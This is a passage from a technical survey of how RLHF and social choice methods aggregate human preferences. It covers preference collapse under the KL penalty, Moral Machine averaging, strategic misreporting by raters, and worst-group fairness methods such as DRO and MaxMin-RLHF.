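where the probabilities $\pi(y)$ must add up to one. The solution, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives step by step, comes from adding a multiplier $\lambda$ for that constraint and setting the derivative for each reply to zero:

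$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{ref}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

Rearranging gives $\log \pi(y) = \log \pi_{ref}(y) + r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant, and so

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{ref}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

In the Bradley-Terry formula, $e^{r_A}$ and $e^{r_B}$ are in the ratio $p$ to $1-p$. Slocum and colleagues substitute this into the solution and get $\pi(A) \propto \pi_{ref}(A)\,p^{1/\beta}$. It is easier to see what happens in terms of odds:

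$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{ref}(A)}{\pi_{ref}(B)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Training multiplies the reference model's odds by the raters' odds raised to the power $1/\beta$. If 80% of raters prefer A, their odds are 4 to 1. At $\beta = 0.1$ the exponent is 10, so training multiplies the odds of A by $4^{10}$, or about 1.05 million. If the reference model gave the two replies equal probability, the trained model gives B about once in a million replies.

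The table shows how often the trained model gives the majority's reply when the reference model is indifferent.

| Raters' split | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 49 | 51% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| 55 to 45 | 55% | 88.2% | over 99.9999% |
| 60 to 40 | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.9999% |
| 80 to 20 | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, citing papers from 2022 to 2024. At the lower end, if 51% of people prefer one answer, the model will almost never give the answer the other 49% prefer.

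The result extends to more than two answers if preferences follow the Plackett-Luce model, in which the ratio between two answers' shares stays the same when other answers are removed. In the inequality survey, a model trained at $\beta = 0.1$ from an indifferent reference would name the minimum wage, which 55% of respondents chose, in 99.996% of replies. It would name education and training, which 20% chose, about once in 25,000 replies, and tax cuts, which 10% chose, about once in 25 million. Real respondents may not fit Plackett-Luce. For example, if one measure were the second choice of most people who preferred the other three, pairwise comparisons would give it a higher score than its share of first choices implies.

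Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, used the term *preference collapse* for the extreme case, in which a model virtually disregards minority preferences. As long as training includes some penalty for departing from the reference model, the optimal model gives a probability above zero to every reply that the reference model could produce. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents a proof of this as a guarantee against collapse, but a reply with a probability of one in 25 million would still satisfy that guarantee.

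Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for the loss of variety because a single number controls both how varied the replies are and how closely they follow the reference model. A developer who wants more varied replies has to accept replies that follow the reference more closely. For fixed rewards, a larger penalty still holds the model closer to its reference and usually preserves more variety. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that variety kept falling without a penalty, and that adding one preserved some of it but lowered training accuracy.

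### How far the formula describes real training

The reference model can matter as much as the raters. Suppose 80% of raters prefer A to B, but the reference model gives A only 10% of the time and B 90%. At $\beta = 1$, the trained model then gives A just 31% of the time, whereas it would have matched the raters' 80/20 split if the reference model had given A and B equally often. Xiao and colleagues compared pairs of replies from a real reference model, based on Llama-2-7B, and found that it often gave one reply nearly all of the pair's probability. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since every extra token multiplies a reply's probability by a number below one. If each extra token had a probability of one half, 20 of them would cancel the millionfold advantage that an 80/20 split produces at $\beta = 0.1$.

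The calculation also treats each view as a single reply, although a model can express any view in thousands of ways. As $\beta$ shrinks, the few highest-scoring replies dominate, so a view can dominate because its best wording scores exceptionally well. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that a behaviour therefore need not become steadily more common as training pressure rises, because a few rare replies with very high rewards can reverse the trend.

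The formula describes the exact optimum, but developers may stop training before reaching it. Xiao and colleagues infer from public information that OpenAI has used early stopping. They argue that this reduces the bias without removing it, because training still moves the model towards the same optimum.

A controlled experiment from October 2026 supports the general direction of the theory but not a simple reading of $\beta$. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. In separate runs, they trained Llama-3.1 towards each side of six cultural values, using reward models fitted to unanimous preferences. They then counted how often the model favoured the trained side on new questions, where the average before training was 50% by design.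 With their $\beta$ inverted to match the one used here, the share was 52% at $\beta = 0.2$, 57% at 0.1 and 69% at 0.05. At 0.02 and below, it exceeded 90% in all but one setting, and it reached 92% at 0.001.

If the reward models had matched the unanimous raters perfectly, the preferred answer should have become almost totally dominant at $\beta = 0.1$. One likely reason for the weak effect is that each reward model learned from only about 240 comparisons, in six or seven training steps, and so may have given the answers similar rewards. The strength of the training pressure depends only on the ratio of the reward gap to $\beta$, so readers can infer little from a published $\beta$ without knowing the scale of the rewards. Under weak pressure, the models kept favouring the answer they had favoured at the start, even when training pushed the other way, as the formula predicts for small gaps.

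The runs also made the models worse at taking the other side on request, and this happened faster with a weaker penalty. Dierking and colleagues caution that their one-sided training doesn't represent how deployed models are trained, since developers combine many objectives. Measurements of deployed models do show reduced variety, but they can't establish that this mechanism causes it.

Much post-training in 2026 rewards checkable answers, so the reward doesn't depend on what most raters prefer. Variety can still disappear. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that when two correct answers earn the same reward, the optimal model gives them in the same ratio as the reference model. If the reference model used one valid method 19 times as often as another, the trained model would too, whatever the value of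 $\beta$. They propose raising the reward for good answers that the reference model rarely gives.

In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), very simple simulated language models trained with right-or-wrong rewards and a penalty of $\beta = 0.02$ reached 99.6% valid output but kept almost no variety. A stronger penalty can preserve variety, but its effect on accuracy depends on the task. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), a penalty of 0.3 kept far more variety than a rival method on a planning task called PantryPlan, and the model solved slightly more problems within eight attempts (83% against 80%). On a mathematical task, the model solved only 21% of problems with the same penalty, against 82% with the rival method.

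### Separating variety from imitation

The repair that Slocum and colleagues propose starts by splitting the KL penalty into its two parts:

$$D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{ref}) = -H(\pi) + H(\pi, \pi_{ref}).$$

$H(\pi)$ is the *entropy*, which is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly over all replies. $H(\pi, \pi_{ref})$ is the *cross-entropy*, which is high when the trained model gives replies that the reference model finds unlikely. Ordinary RLHF puts the same price $\beta$ on both. *Soft Preference Learning* gives entropy its own weight $\alpha$ and maximises

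$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi, \pi_{ref}).$$

The same steps as before give the optimum

$$\pi(A) \propto \pi_{ref}(A)^{\beta/\alpha}\, p^{1/\alpha}.$$

Setting $\alpha = \beta$ gives ordinary RLHF. At $\alpha = 1$, the exponent on $p$ is 1 and the amplification disappears. Slocum and colleagues say that this restores proportional representation, but the reference model still has some influence. If the reference model favours the minority's reply by 9 to 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the trained model gives an 80% majority's reply 76% of the time. If the reference model favours the minority's reply by a million to one, that figure falls to about 50%.

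Setting $\beta$ to zero would remove that influence, and the model would match the reward model's shares exactly. Xiao and colleagues, who arrived at this version independently, found that it can make the text unreadable, because most possible strings of tokens are gibberish and a reward model trained on sensible replies may not score them all low enough to exclude them. With a small model, OPT-1.3B, the method raised perplexity from about 7 to 2,344 (lower values generally indicate more natural text). They then limited the matching to replies with a reasonably high probability under the reference model. This reduced their measure of the gap between the language model and the reward model by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B.

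Even when a model gives individual replies in proportion to raters' preferences, it may not express each view in proportion to its support. Suppose 80% of raters prefer any statement of view A to any statement of view B, and the model can word A in two ways and B in eight. At $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, each wording of A is four times as likely as each wording of B, but B has four times as many wordings, so the minority view gets half the replies.

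Slocum and colleagues tested Soft Preference Learning on versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model. When asked for short stories about a doctor and a relative, the model trained with ordinary DPO kept giving the doctor the same name. The usual remedy is to raise the *temperature*, which flattens the probabilities one token at a time, but this soon produced broken text. Soft Preference Learning flattens the probabilities of whole replies without changing their ranking, and it gave more variety for a given loss of quality on all nine combinations of measures. With 128 attempts at each of the hardest questions in a set of school mathematics problems, it also beat ordinary DPO by 10%. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium questions, because the most likely approach usually worked.

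The best results came from a setting between ordinary training and full proportionality. Quality fell as $\alpha$ approached 1, though the text never became mostly nonsense. Intermediate settings are much closer to majority rule than their values may suggest. The story examples used $\alpha = 0.2$. At that setting, if 80% of raters prefer one of two answers and the reference model gives both equal probability, the trained model gives the majority answer 99.9% of the time. At 0.4, the next setting tested, it does so 97% of the time.

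### Disagreement as noise

Slocum and colleagues suggest that errors in the data may partly explain the drop in quality. They report that raters disagree in 37% of cases in HH-RLHF, which they used for training, and cite work that attributes much of this to random error. If so, amplifying the majority helps for the same reason that a vote among several fallible judges is more reliable than one judge. Xiao and colleagues also cite a 37% disagreement rate, but as an example of how much people's preferences naturally vary.

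Rater error and real differences of opinion can produce the same rate of disagreement. Suppose all raters would agree on the better reply if they judged carefully, but each picks the wrong one 24.5% of the time. Two raters then disagree in 37% of cases, since $2 \times 0.245 \times 0.755 = 0.37$. They would disagree equally often if nobody made mistakes but 24.5% of people held a different view on every question. The pooled comparisons are identical, so in both cases training at $\beta = 0.1$ produces a model that gives the less popular reply about once in 77,000 times. This removes nearly all the errors in the first case, but in the second it nearly eliminates the views of about a quarter of the population.

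More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't settle which case applies. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reports that pairwise choices can't identify the mixture of rater types behind them, and that rankings of at least three replies are needed. Asking the same people the same question again would also help. In the example, careless raters would contradict themselves 37% of the time and raters with settled views never would, although someone with a lasting misconception would be just as consistent.

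There is good evidence that some of the disagreement between raters is noise. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates noise rates in public preference datasets that range from minor to nearly 50%, the point at which labels carry no information. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some raters have no preference between two replies and choose one only because they were asked. A model that reproduced those answers in proportion would not represent anyone's views. But the noise estimates may include some real differences in values, because complex and ambiguous prompts attract the most disagreement, and people with different values would also disagree on those prompts.

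Random error also shouldn't depend on who the rater is. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier findings that majority voting over labels can under-represent particular social groups, which wouldn't happen if all raters were equally prone to random error. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) cites research in which models predicted the majority's preferences well but systematically mispredicted the minority's. Someone with minority preferences on formality, detail and style then gets a model that suits them on none of the three.

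Variety can be worth keeping even when people barely care which answer they get. If raters are almost evenly split between two synonyms, neither choice is wrong and little is lost by using either word. Slocum and colleagues note that ordinary preference training would still pick one of them nearly every time.

Treating disagreement as noise is therefore well justified for arithmetic but not for tax policy, and a single $\alpha$ for the whole dataset can't treat them differently. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) separates errors from disagreement in the data, by discarding logically inconsistent labels while modelling differences in how good or bad raters consider a reply. Dierking and colleagues separate them during training. A judge model decides whether a prompt raises a particular value question, and if it does, training pushes the model's answers towards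 a chosen mix of views. In theory, this changes how often each view appears without changing how replies are ranked within each view, so it avoids the problem of views with many wordings. They have tried it in only two small settings, where it moved the mix closer to the target while training still raised the reward on a different value. A developer who uses this method must specify the mix in advance, and so must decide openly how much of the disagreement to keep.

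## Averaging people's values to reach one decision

A chatbot that answers millions of people can give different answers in chosen proportions, such as 70% one and 30% another. But a self-driving car whose brakes have failed must either swerve or stay on course, so its choice will go against some people's preferences. *Social choice theory* is the mathematical study of how to combine conflicting preferences into one decision. Its oldest results concern elections, and researchers have also applied it to self-driving cars, kidney allocation, food donations and chatbots.

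### One set of weights from 1.3 million people

Moral Machine was a website that showed visitors a car with failed brakes and asked which of two groups it should spare. *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018) describes 40 million such decisions, in ten languages, from 233 countries and territories. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) proposed letting answers like these decide what a car does when it has no technical way to avoid a crash and the law doesn't settle the matter. The study used 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 voters.

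They described each outcome by a list of 23 numbers, $x$. These record whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and how many there are of each of 20 types, from pregnant women to dogs. For each voter $i$ they fitted a list of 23 weights, $\beta_i$, so that the outcomes the voter chose tended to get a higher score $\beta_i \cdot x$, the sum of each number times its weight. They then took the mean of all $N$ voters' weights,

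$$\bar\beta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\beta_i,$$

and the car picks the option with the highest $\bar\beta \cdot x$. Averaging in advance saves time, because a car about to crash can't consult 1.3 million separate models.

Noothigattu and colleagues compared this shortcut with a vote among the voters' fitted models. The two methods chose the same option in 98.2% of test cases with two options and 95.1% of those with ten. With two options, the vote is decided by simple majority, so the test shows that the mean usually reproduces the majority's choice, but it doesn't measure how often other voters get the option they prefer.

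It also doesn't show that the fitted models resemble the voters. Each voter had made about 14 comparisons, too few to estimate 23 weights reliably. Noothigattu and colleagues accept that more data may be necessary, but it may not be enough. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) fitted similar models to Moral Machine users with about 69 comparisons each, and the models correctly predicted only 60.1% of held-out choices. Their average logarithmic loss was 1.005, worse than the 0.69 that results from assigning every option a 50% probability. Averaging over a million voters largely cancels random errors, as Noothigattu and colleagues hoped, but it doesn't remove errors that most voters' models share.

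Noothigattu and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, every common voting rule would pick the option with the highest average score. The proof applies to the summary model, in which everyone has the same weights and people differ only by random noise. It doesn't settle the old argument over which rule is best, because taking the mean has already removed the disagreement that makes voting rules conflict.

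The mean also depends on who visited the website and which questions they were given. Every voter counts equally, so a country counts in proportion to its visitors. MIT News reported that only 130 countries supplied 100 or more responses. *The Moral Machine experiment* found that countries fall into three major clusters with different preferences, so a worldwide mean may not suit any of them. Noothigattu and colleagues concede that features such as gender and profession are contentious. Once a feature is included, its average weight will almost never be exactly zero, so it will affect the car's decisions unless someone overrides the data.

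### Why the angle between two groups matters

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied how this averaging affects a minority. In their model, the minority makes up a share $\alpha$ of the population, and everyone within a group has the same weights. A list of weights is a *vector*, which can be drawn as an arrow. Only the arrow's direction affects which option scores higher, so they set every arrow's length to 1.

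A group prefers option $x$ to option $y$ when the difference $x - y$ points less than 90 degrees away from the group's arrow. Suppose that differences are equally likely to point in any direction. Two groups whose arrows are an angle $\theta$ apart then disagree on a share $\theta/180°$ of all choices. The average arrow lies between them, at an angle $\varphi$ from the majority's, where

$$\tan\varphi = \frac{\alpha\sin\theta}{1-\alpha+\alpha\cos\theta}.$$

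Whenever the choice based on average values differs from the majority's, it matches the minority's, so the minority wins a share $\varphi/\theta$ of the disputed choices. The table gives the results for a minority of 30% when everybody reports honestly.

| Angle between the groups | Choices in dispute | Disputes the minority wins | Share of all choices the minority loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 30% | 12% |
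| 90° | 50% | 26% | 37% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% | 73% |

The minority's share of wins falls as the groups' values diverge because the average takes into account how much each group cares. It adds 0.7 times the majority's margin between the two options to 0.3 times the minority's, so the minority wins a dispute only when its margin is more than $7/3$ times as large. If the groups' values are similar, they disagree only on choices where both have small margins, and the minority's margin is large enough to win about 30% of these disputes. If the groups are nearly opposed, a choice that matters a lot to one usually matters about as much to the other. At 180 degrees, the margins are always equal, so the minority never wins.

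Averaging is still better for this minority than a majority vote on each choice, which would give it nothing at any angle. But that advantage disappears as the groups move apart, when the minority has the most to lose.

Real groups aren't uniform. Feffer and colleagues made them uniform only to isolate the effect of averaging. Fixing the length of the arrows also affects the results. In the method of Noothigattu and colleagues, a voter who answers more consistently gets larger weights and has more influence on the mean, so a minority could do better than the table suggests if it is decisive, or worse if it is hesitant.

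### When people misreport their values

If the groups' arrows are 90 degrees apart and the majority works out that it loses 26% of disputes by reporting its values honestly, it can report an arrow about 25 degrees from its true one, in the direction away from the minority's. The average then matches the majority's true arrow, and the minority wins no disputes. The minority can't recover by exaggerating in turn, because its true arrow is at right angles to this average and so already pulls it as far as possible.

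The majority can make a report like this whatever the minority says. Feffer and colleagues conclude that the majority wins every dispute in any *pure equilibrium*, where neither group randomises or gains by changing its report alone. Such an equilibrium exists only if the angle between the groups is below $180° - \arcsin\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$, or about 154.6 degrees for a 30% minority. At larger angles, one side can always gain by changing its report, so the outcome never settles.

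To answer strategically, people would need to know the sizes of the groups and the direction of the average, though Feffer and colleagues argue informally that they wouldn't need to coordinate. Visitors to a website about imaginary crashes had little reason to try, but raters who know that their answers will shape a widely used model have more. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. In the paper's example, one rater who disagrees with all the others gains control by claiming to care about a feature that matters to nobody.

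A method is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method with $k$ raters achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average welfare, so with ten raters it could lose nine-tenths. The proof uses a classic theorem about elections, under which a strategyproof voting rule that doesn't use chance must either follow one fixed voter's choice or always choose between the same two options. The worst case may be rare, but collecting more data doesn't remove it.

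### Medians, lotteries and the worst-off

The table below applies four rules to honest groups of 70% and 30% that are 150 degrees apart.

| Rule | Disputes the minority wins | Can one person gain by lying? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the weights | 12.5% | Yes |
| Median of each weight | 0% | No |
| One person chosen at random | 30% on average | No |
| Best result for the worse-off group | 50% | Yes |

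The median resists lying because exaggerating a weight that is already above the middle doesn't move the middle, though a group acting together can still manipulate it. Its main defect is that when people fall into two uniform groups, the median of every weight is the majority's. It can also produce values that nobody holds. If three people each care about only one feature, and each about a different one, the median weight on every feature is zero, so the resulting system gives no weight to any feature. Kleine Buening and colleagues built a method around the median that is approximately strategyproof and approaches the best average welfare as the number of raters and comparisons increases. The method requires a system that can adjust each feature of its behaviour independently, which a car can't do if sparing a pedestrian means killing a passenger.

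Following one randomly chosen person is called *random dictatorship*. People gain nothing by lying, because a person's report either decides the matter or has no effect. Each group also gets its way in proportion to its size, whatever the angle between the groups' values. Feffer and colleagues recount that economists have nonetheless called the method unattractive, because it leaves too much to chance and ignores everybody except the person drawn. It would also give a small group with monstrous views its proportional share of decisions.

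Random dictatorship also ignores how much people care. In the earlier example of a mild 60% majority and a strong 40% minority, following a random rater gives a mean utility of 1.16, against 2 for always siding with the minority and 1.3 for tossing a coin. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss has no upper limit in the worst case. They also measured it on real preferences, as a share of the welfare-maximising model's gain over random choice. The loss was 15.7% for kidney allocation, 26.0% for chatbot replies, 31.0% for food donations and 41.8% for Moral Machine, and it was larger where majorities were narrower. They also show that the lottery is unnecessary, because a single model that varies its answers can match each person's average welfare under the lottery or come arbitrarily close to it.

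A *max-min* rule makes the worst-off party as well off as possible. In Feffer and colleagues' model, this puts the result exactly halfway between the two arrows, so each side wins half of the disputes, even if the minority is only 1%. The rule also rewards exaggeration. A minority whose true arrow is 90 degrees from an honest majority's could report 170 degrees, move the halfway point to 85, and win 94% of disputes.

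Wojtowicz and colleagues test a milder version, which maximises total welfare but guarantees everyone a minimum by giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. Among 2,387 people who had rated chatbot replies, the welfare-maximising model and random dictatorship would each have left some worse off than random choice. A guaranteed minimum prevented this but lowered average welfare because of a small number of people. Whether that is a reason to drop the guarantee depends on why those few object, since protecting someone from serious harm can lower others' welfare as much as accommodating someone who merely has unusual tastes.

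### Discussion before counting

All of these rules take people's preferences as given. Deliberation aims to change those preferences by having people exchange reasons before they vote. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), a review of 94 papers, objects that social choice theory describes idealised, fictional agents rather than the values of real people. This is a strong objection to treating 14 clicks on a website as a person's ethics. It is a weaker objection to the results of Feffer and colleagues, who show that averaging fails a minority even when everyone has perfectly clear and stable values.

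*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) calls for both discussion and voting, and at more stages of development than the final training. The public could help decide whether to build a system at all, which data to use and what the system should optimise. Most of those affected aren't experts, so they would need discussion and advice before forming a view. Some groups have already tried *alignment assemblies*, in which members of the public deliberate about AI. The main defect of deliberation is that it may end without agreement, and then the participants need one of the other rules. It is also slow, and only a few people can take part at length, so someone must choose them. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that a deliberative council could settle how much weight each group gets, but someone would first have to decide how much weight each group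 gets on the council.

Sometimes nobody needs a single decision. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) favours many sources of authority over AI rather than one system that tries to represent everybody. Countries already set their own traffic laws, and the three clusters of countries in the Moral Machine data could each have their own rules for self-driving cars. Fewer people would be overruled, but every country would still have dissenting minorities.

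### Keeping the result up to date

Even a fair average of people's values becomes outdated as those values change. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, imagines that the researchers who founded the field of AI at Dartmouth in 1956 had succeeded in building an AI system and had given it the values of their time. People who relied on it today would find it repressive, and its wide use would hold back moral change. Repeating the whole training process whenever values shift would prevent this, but developers might put it off because of the cost.

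In Freedman's proposal, developers first learn a small set of scoring functions that capture the main ways people's preferences vary. This step takes the most work, and the functions stay fixed afterwards. Developers then represent each person as a short list of weights on those functions, which takes only a few comparisons to estimate. A jury of these personal models ranks several candidate answers, and a voting rule picks the winner. To update the system, developers recruit new people, fit their weights and retire the oldest jurors.

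If jurors serve for $\omega$ rounds of recruitment and the population's values move by at most $\delta$ per round, the gap between the jury's values and the population's is at most

$$\text{fitting error} + \text{sampling error} + \frac{(\omega-1)\,\delta}{2}.$$

Keeping jurors for ten rounds adds up to $4.5\delta$ of staleness. Keeping them for one round avoids this, but the jury is then a tenth of the size and represents the population less accurately.

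The choice of voting rule matters more when jurors disagree. Freedman simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries and had juries of 30 choose among answers on gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. Four voting rules produced the same winner in seven of nine cases when all jurors came from one century, but in only one of three cases when the centuries were mixed. Freedman wrote the simulated values by hand, so the experiment shows how the method works but not how real values change.

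AI models tend to produce many versions of the same answer, which complicates the choice of voting rule. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, warn that adding near-copies of one answer can change the scores of the others under the Borda count, which ordinary reward models approximate. Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the weakest candidate in each round, because adding a near-copy doesn't change the outcome.

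The method has two limits even if every part works. The scoring functions stay fixed, so the jury can't express a concern that didn't show up in the original data. The method also tracks any change in values, so it would follow a society that was becoming more repressive as closely as one that was becoming less repressive. Freedman notes that it works the same way forward or backward in time, which is why historical data can test it.

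## Fairness to minorities and to people far from the average

People who call an AI system unfair to minorities may be making any of four complaints, and fixing one can leave the others unchanged or make them worse. For example, a minority group can have a fair say in the design of a voice assistant that still mishears their accent.

One complaint is that a system makes more mistakes for some people than for others. Another is that a group's preferences count for little in deciding how the system behaves. Averaging voters' values to guide self-driving cars does this to minorities who differ sharply from the majority, and *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) reports that averaging raters' preferences in RLHF does it too, at least in controlled data. A group can also be missing from what the system writes. Wu and Bodhwani imagine a subgroup whose members split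 70, 20 and 10% between three answers, and a model that predicts 70, 30 and 0%. Only a tenth of the model's probability is misplaced, but the model never gives the answer that one member in ten would give. Finally, a system can stereotype a group, as language models can do when a prompt asks them to answer as one of its members. A developer who adds group labels to prompts to include a missing group might therefore get stereotypes instead.

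### Why average error favours the majority

Suppose 90% of a speech recogniser's users have a common accent and 10% a rarer one. System A mishears 2% of the majority's words and 30% of the minority's, so its average error is 4.8%. System B mishears 4.5% and 10%, for an average of 5.05%. A developer who minimises average error will choose A, although it makes three times as many mistakes as B with the minority's speech. This can happen without any prejudice, because cutting the majority's error by one percentage point lowers the average nine times as much as doing the same for the minority. B would have the lower average only if the minority made up more than one in nine users.

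A system that models the average human can make fewer mistakes in total, which is an argument for it. But that total depends on who still uses the system, and *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) showed that the gap between groups can widen over time. People who get poor service leave and stop supplying data, so the next version serves the rest of their group even worse.

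In the simplest example, two groups of equal size sit at −1 and +1, and a system gives everyone the same number. Each user's loss is the squared distance from that number. The best number at first is 0, which treats both groups alike. Suppose the share of users who stay after each round is $e^{-\text{loss}}$, and equal numbers of new users join each group. If one group becomes slightly larger, the best number, which is the mean, moves towards it, more of its members stay, and the imbalance grows by about 10% in the next round. The system ends up giving everyone the larger group's number. If the loss is the absolute distance instead, the best number is the median, which jumps to the larger group's value as soon as that group has any lead.

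The loop depends on dissatisfied users leaving, so it describes an optional app better than software that an employer or a hospital requires people to use, because those people can't leave even if the software serves them badly.

### Training for the worst-off group

A developer could instead minimise the error of whichever group has the highest error. Hashimoto and colleagues compare this approach to the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which favours the arrangement that makes the worst-off group as well off as possible. They add that the approach is open to the same objections as Rawls's principle, including that it is extremely risk-averse. A third speech recogniser, C, which has the same error for everybody, shows why that objection matters.

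| System | Majority's error | Minority's error | Average error | Worst group's error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 30% | **4.8%** | 30% | 93.6 |
| B | 4.5% | 10% | 5.05% | 10% | **28.2** |
| C | 9.9% | 9.9% | 9.9% | **9.9%** | 98.0 |

C is best by the worst-group standard. Compared with B, it makes one fewer mistake per thousand words for the minority and more than twice as many mistakes for the majority. Averaging the squared error rates favours B, because a 30% error rate then counts 225 times as much as a 2% one. This method resembles an alternative that the economist John Harsanyi defended against Rawls, which still sums over everybody but gives more weight to gains for people who are badly off. How much more weight those gains should get is a value judgement.

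Developers often don't know which group a user belongs to. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore use *distributionally robust optimisation*, which minimises the loss under the worst reweighting of the data within a set limit. In practice, the developer picks a threshold $\eta$ and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(\ell - \eta,\, 0)^2\right],$$

where $\ell$ is one person's loss. People with losses below the threshold drop out of the calculation, and the rest count by the square of their excess. The smaller the group that the developer wants to protect, the higher the threshold should be. With a threshold of 5, and the same error for everyone within a group, system A scores 62.5 and system B scores 2.5, and nobody had to record a user's accent.

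The main drawback is sensitivity to noise. If 1% of the recordings had the wrong transcript, so that every word counted as misheard, they would add about 90 to the score, more than the 62.5 from the whole minority under system A. Training would then focus on fitting the bad transcripts. Methods from classical robust statistics do the reverse and discard such cases. Hashimoto and colleagues call it an open question whether any method can both protect unknown minorities and resist bad data, since an adversary could create examples that look like a neglected group.

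Hashimoto and colleagues tested robust training on autocomplete systems. A thousand online workers copied tweets, half of them in African-American English and half in Standard American English, then rated the system and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used the answers to simulate how the user base would change. Robust training raised median satisfaction among users of African-American English from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and their retention from 70% to 85%, and lowered both only slightly for users of Standard American English. The ratings came from real people, but the researchers assigned them a dialect to copy and did not observe whether anyone actually stopped using the system.

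A version called Group DRO replaces the threshold with named groups. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that Group DRO needs a group label for every training and validation example. A large network can also memorise the few minority examples, which lowers the group's training error without helping its other members. Developers therefore have to constrain the network and stop training early. Cao and Li (2026) prove in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* that an efficient method can come within a constant factor of the best possible result for the worst-off group, even when labels contain arbitrary errors. Their proof covers a single artificial neuron, though a training rule it inspired showed promise in language-model pretraining.

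### Worst-off groups in preference training

Preference training is less accurate for people whose values are uncommon in the training data, just as speech recognition is less accurate for uncommon accents. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) fitted one reward model to the choices of two simulated groups with different tastes. When the groups were the same size, the model predicted one group's choices correctly 67% of the time and the other's 70%. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

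Their remedy first sorts users into groups by their choices. The algorithm assigns each user to whichever of several reward models best predicts that user's choices, refits each model on its own users, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. It then trains the language model by repeatedly finding the group with the lowest reward and improving the replies for that group. In one test, the minority preferred the new model's replies to the starting model's 60% of the time, compared with 45% after ordinary training on the ten-to-one data, with no loss for the majority. However, GPT-4 simulated the users and judged the replies, and the test had only 50 prompts.

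The choice of preferences may also explain why the majority lost nothing. In a smaller experiment on film reviews, the majority wanted positive reviews and hardly cared about length, while the minority wanted short ones and hardly cared about sentiment, so a short, positive review suited both. If the two groups had opposed values, no reply would satisfy both, and the minority's gains would come at the majority's expense.

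The method works worst for small groups, which need it most, because they supply few comparisons for learning their tastes. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film-review experiment in *SharedRep-RLHF* and found that the minority had to supply about 20% of the data to come close to parity. They propose using everybody's choices to learn which traits matter in replies, such as length or tone, and each group's own choices only to learn how much weight it gives each trait. Their approach raised win rates by up to 20% over MaxMin-RLHF. It should help most when groups weigh the same traits differently, and less when a minority cares about a trait that nobody else notices.

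Mukherjee and colleagues also prove that, in their setting, the group with the lowest reward is the one whose preferred replies are most spread out. So the "worst-off" group may be the one with the least definite preferences, not necessarily the one the system harms most.

All these methods produce one model that behaves the same way towards everybody. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, drop that restriction, because chatbots with user accounts already have some information about each user. The developer defines groups of users in advance, and the groups may overlap. Training a separate model for every combination of memberships would be impractical, since 20 groups allow over a million combinations. Their algorithm instead learns a single policy that takes a user's groups into account. It guarantees that, on average within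 each group, members wouldn't much prefer any fixed mix of replies to the ones they get.

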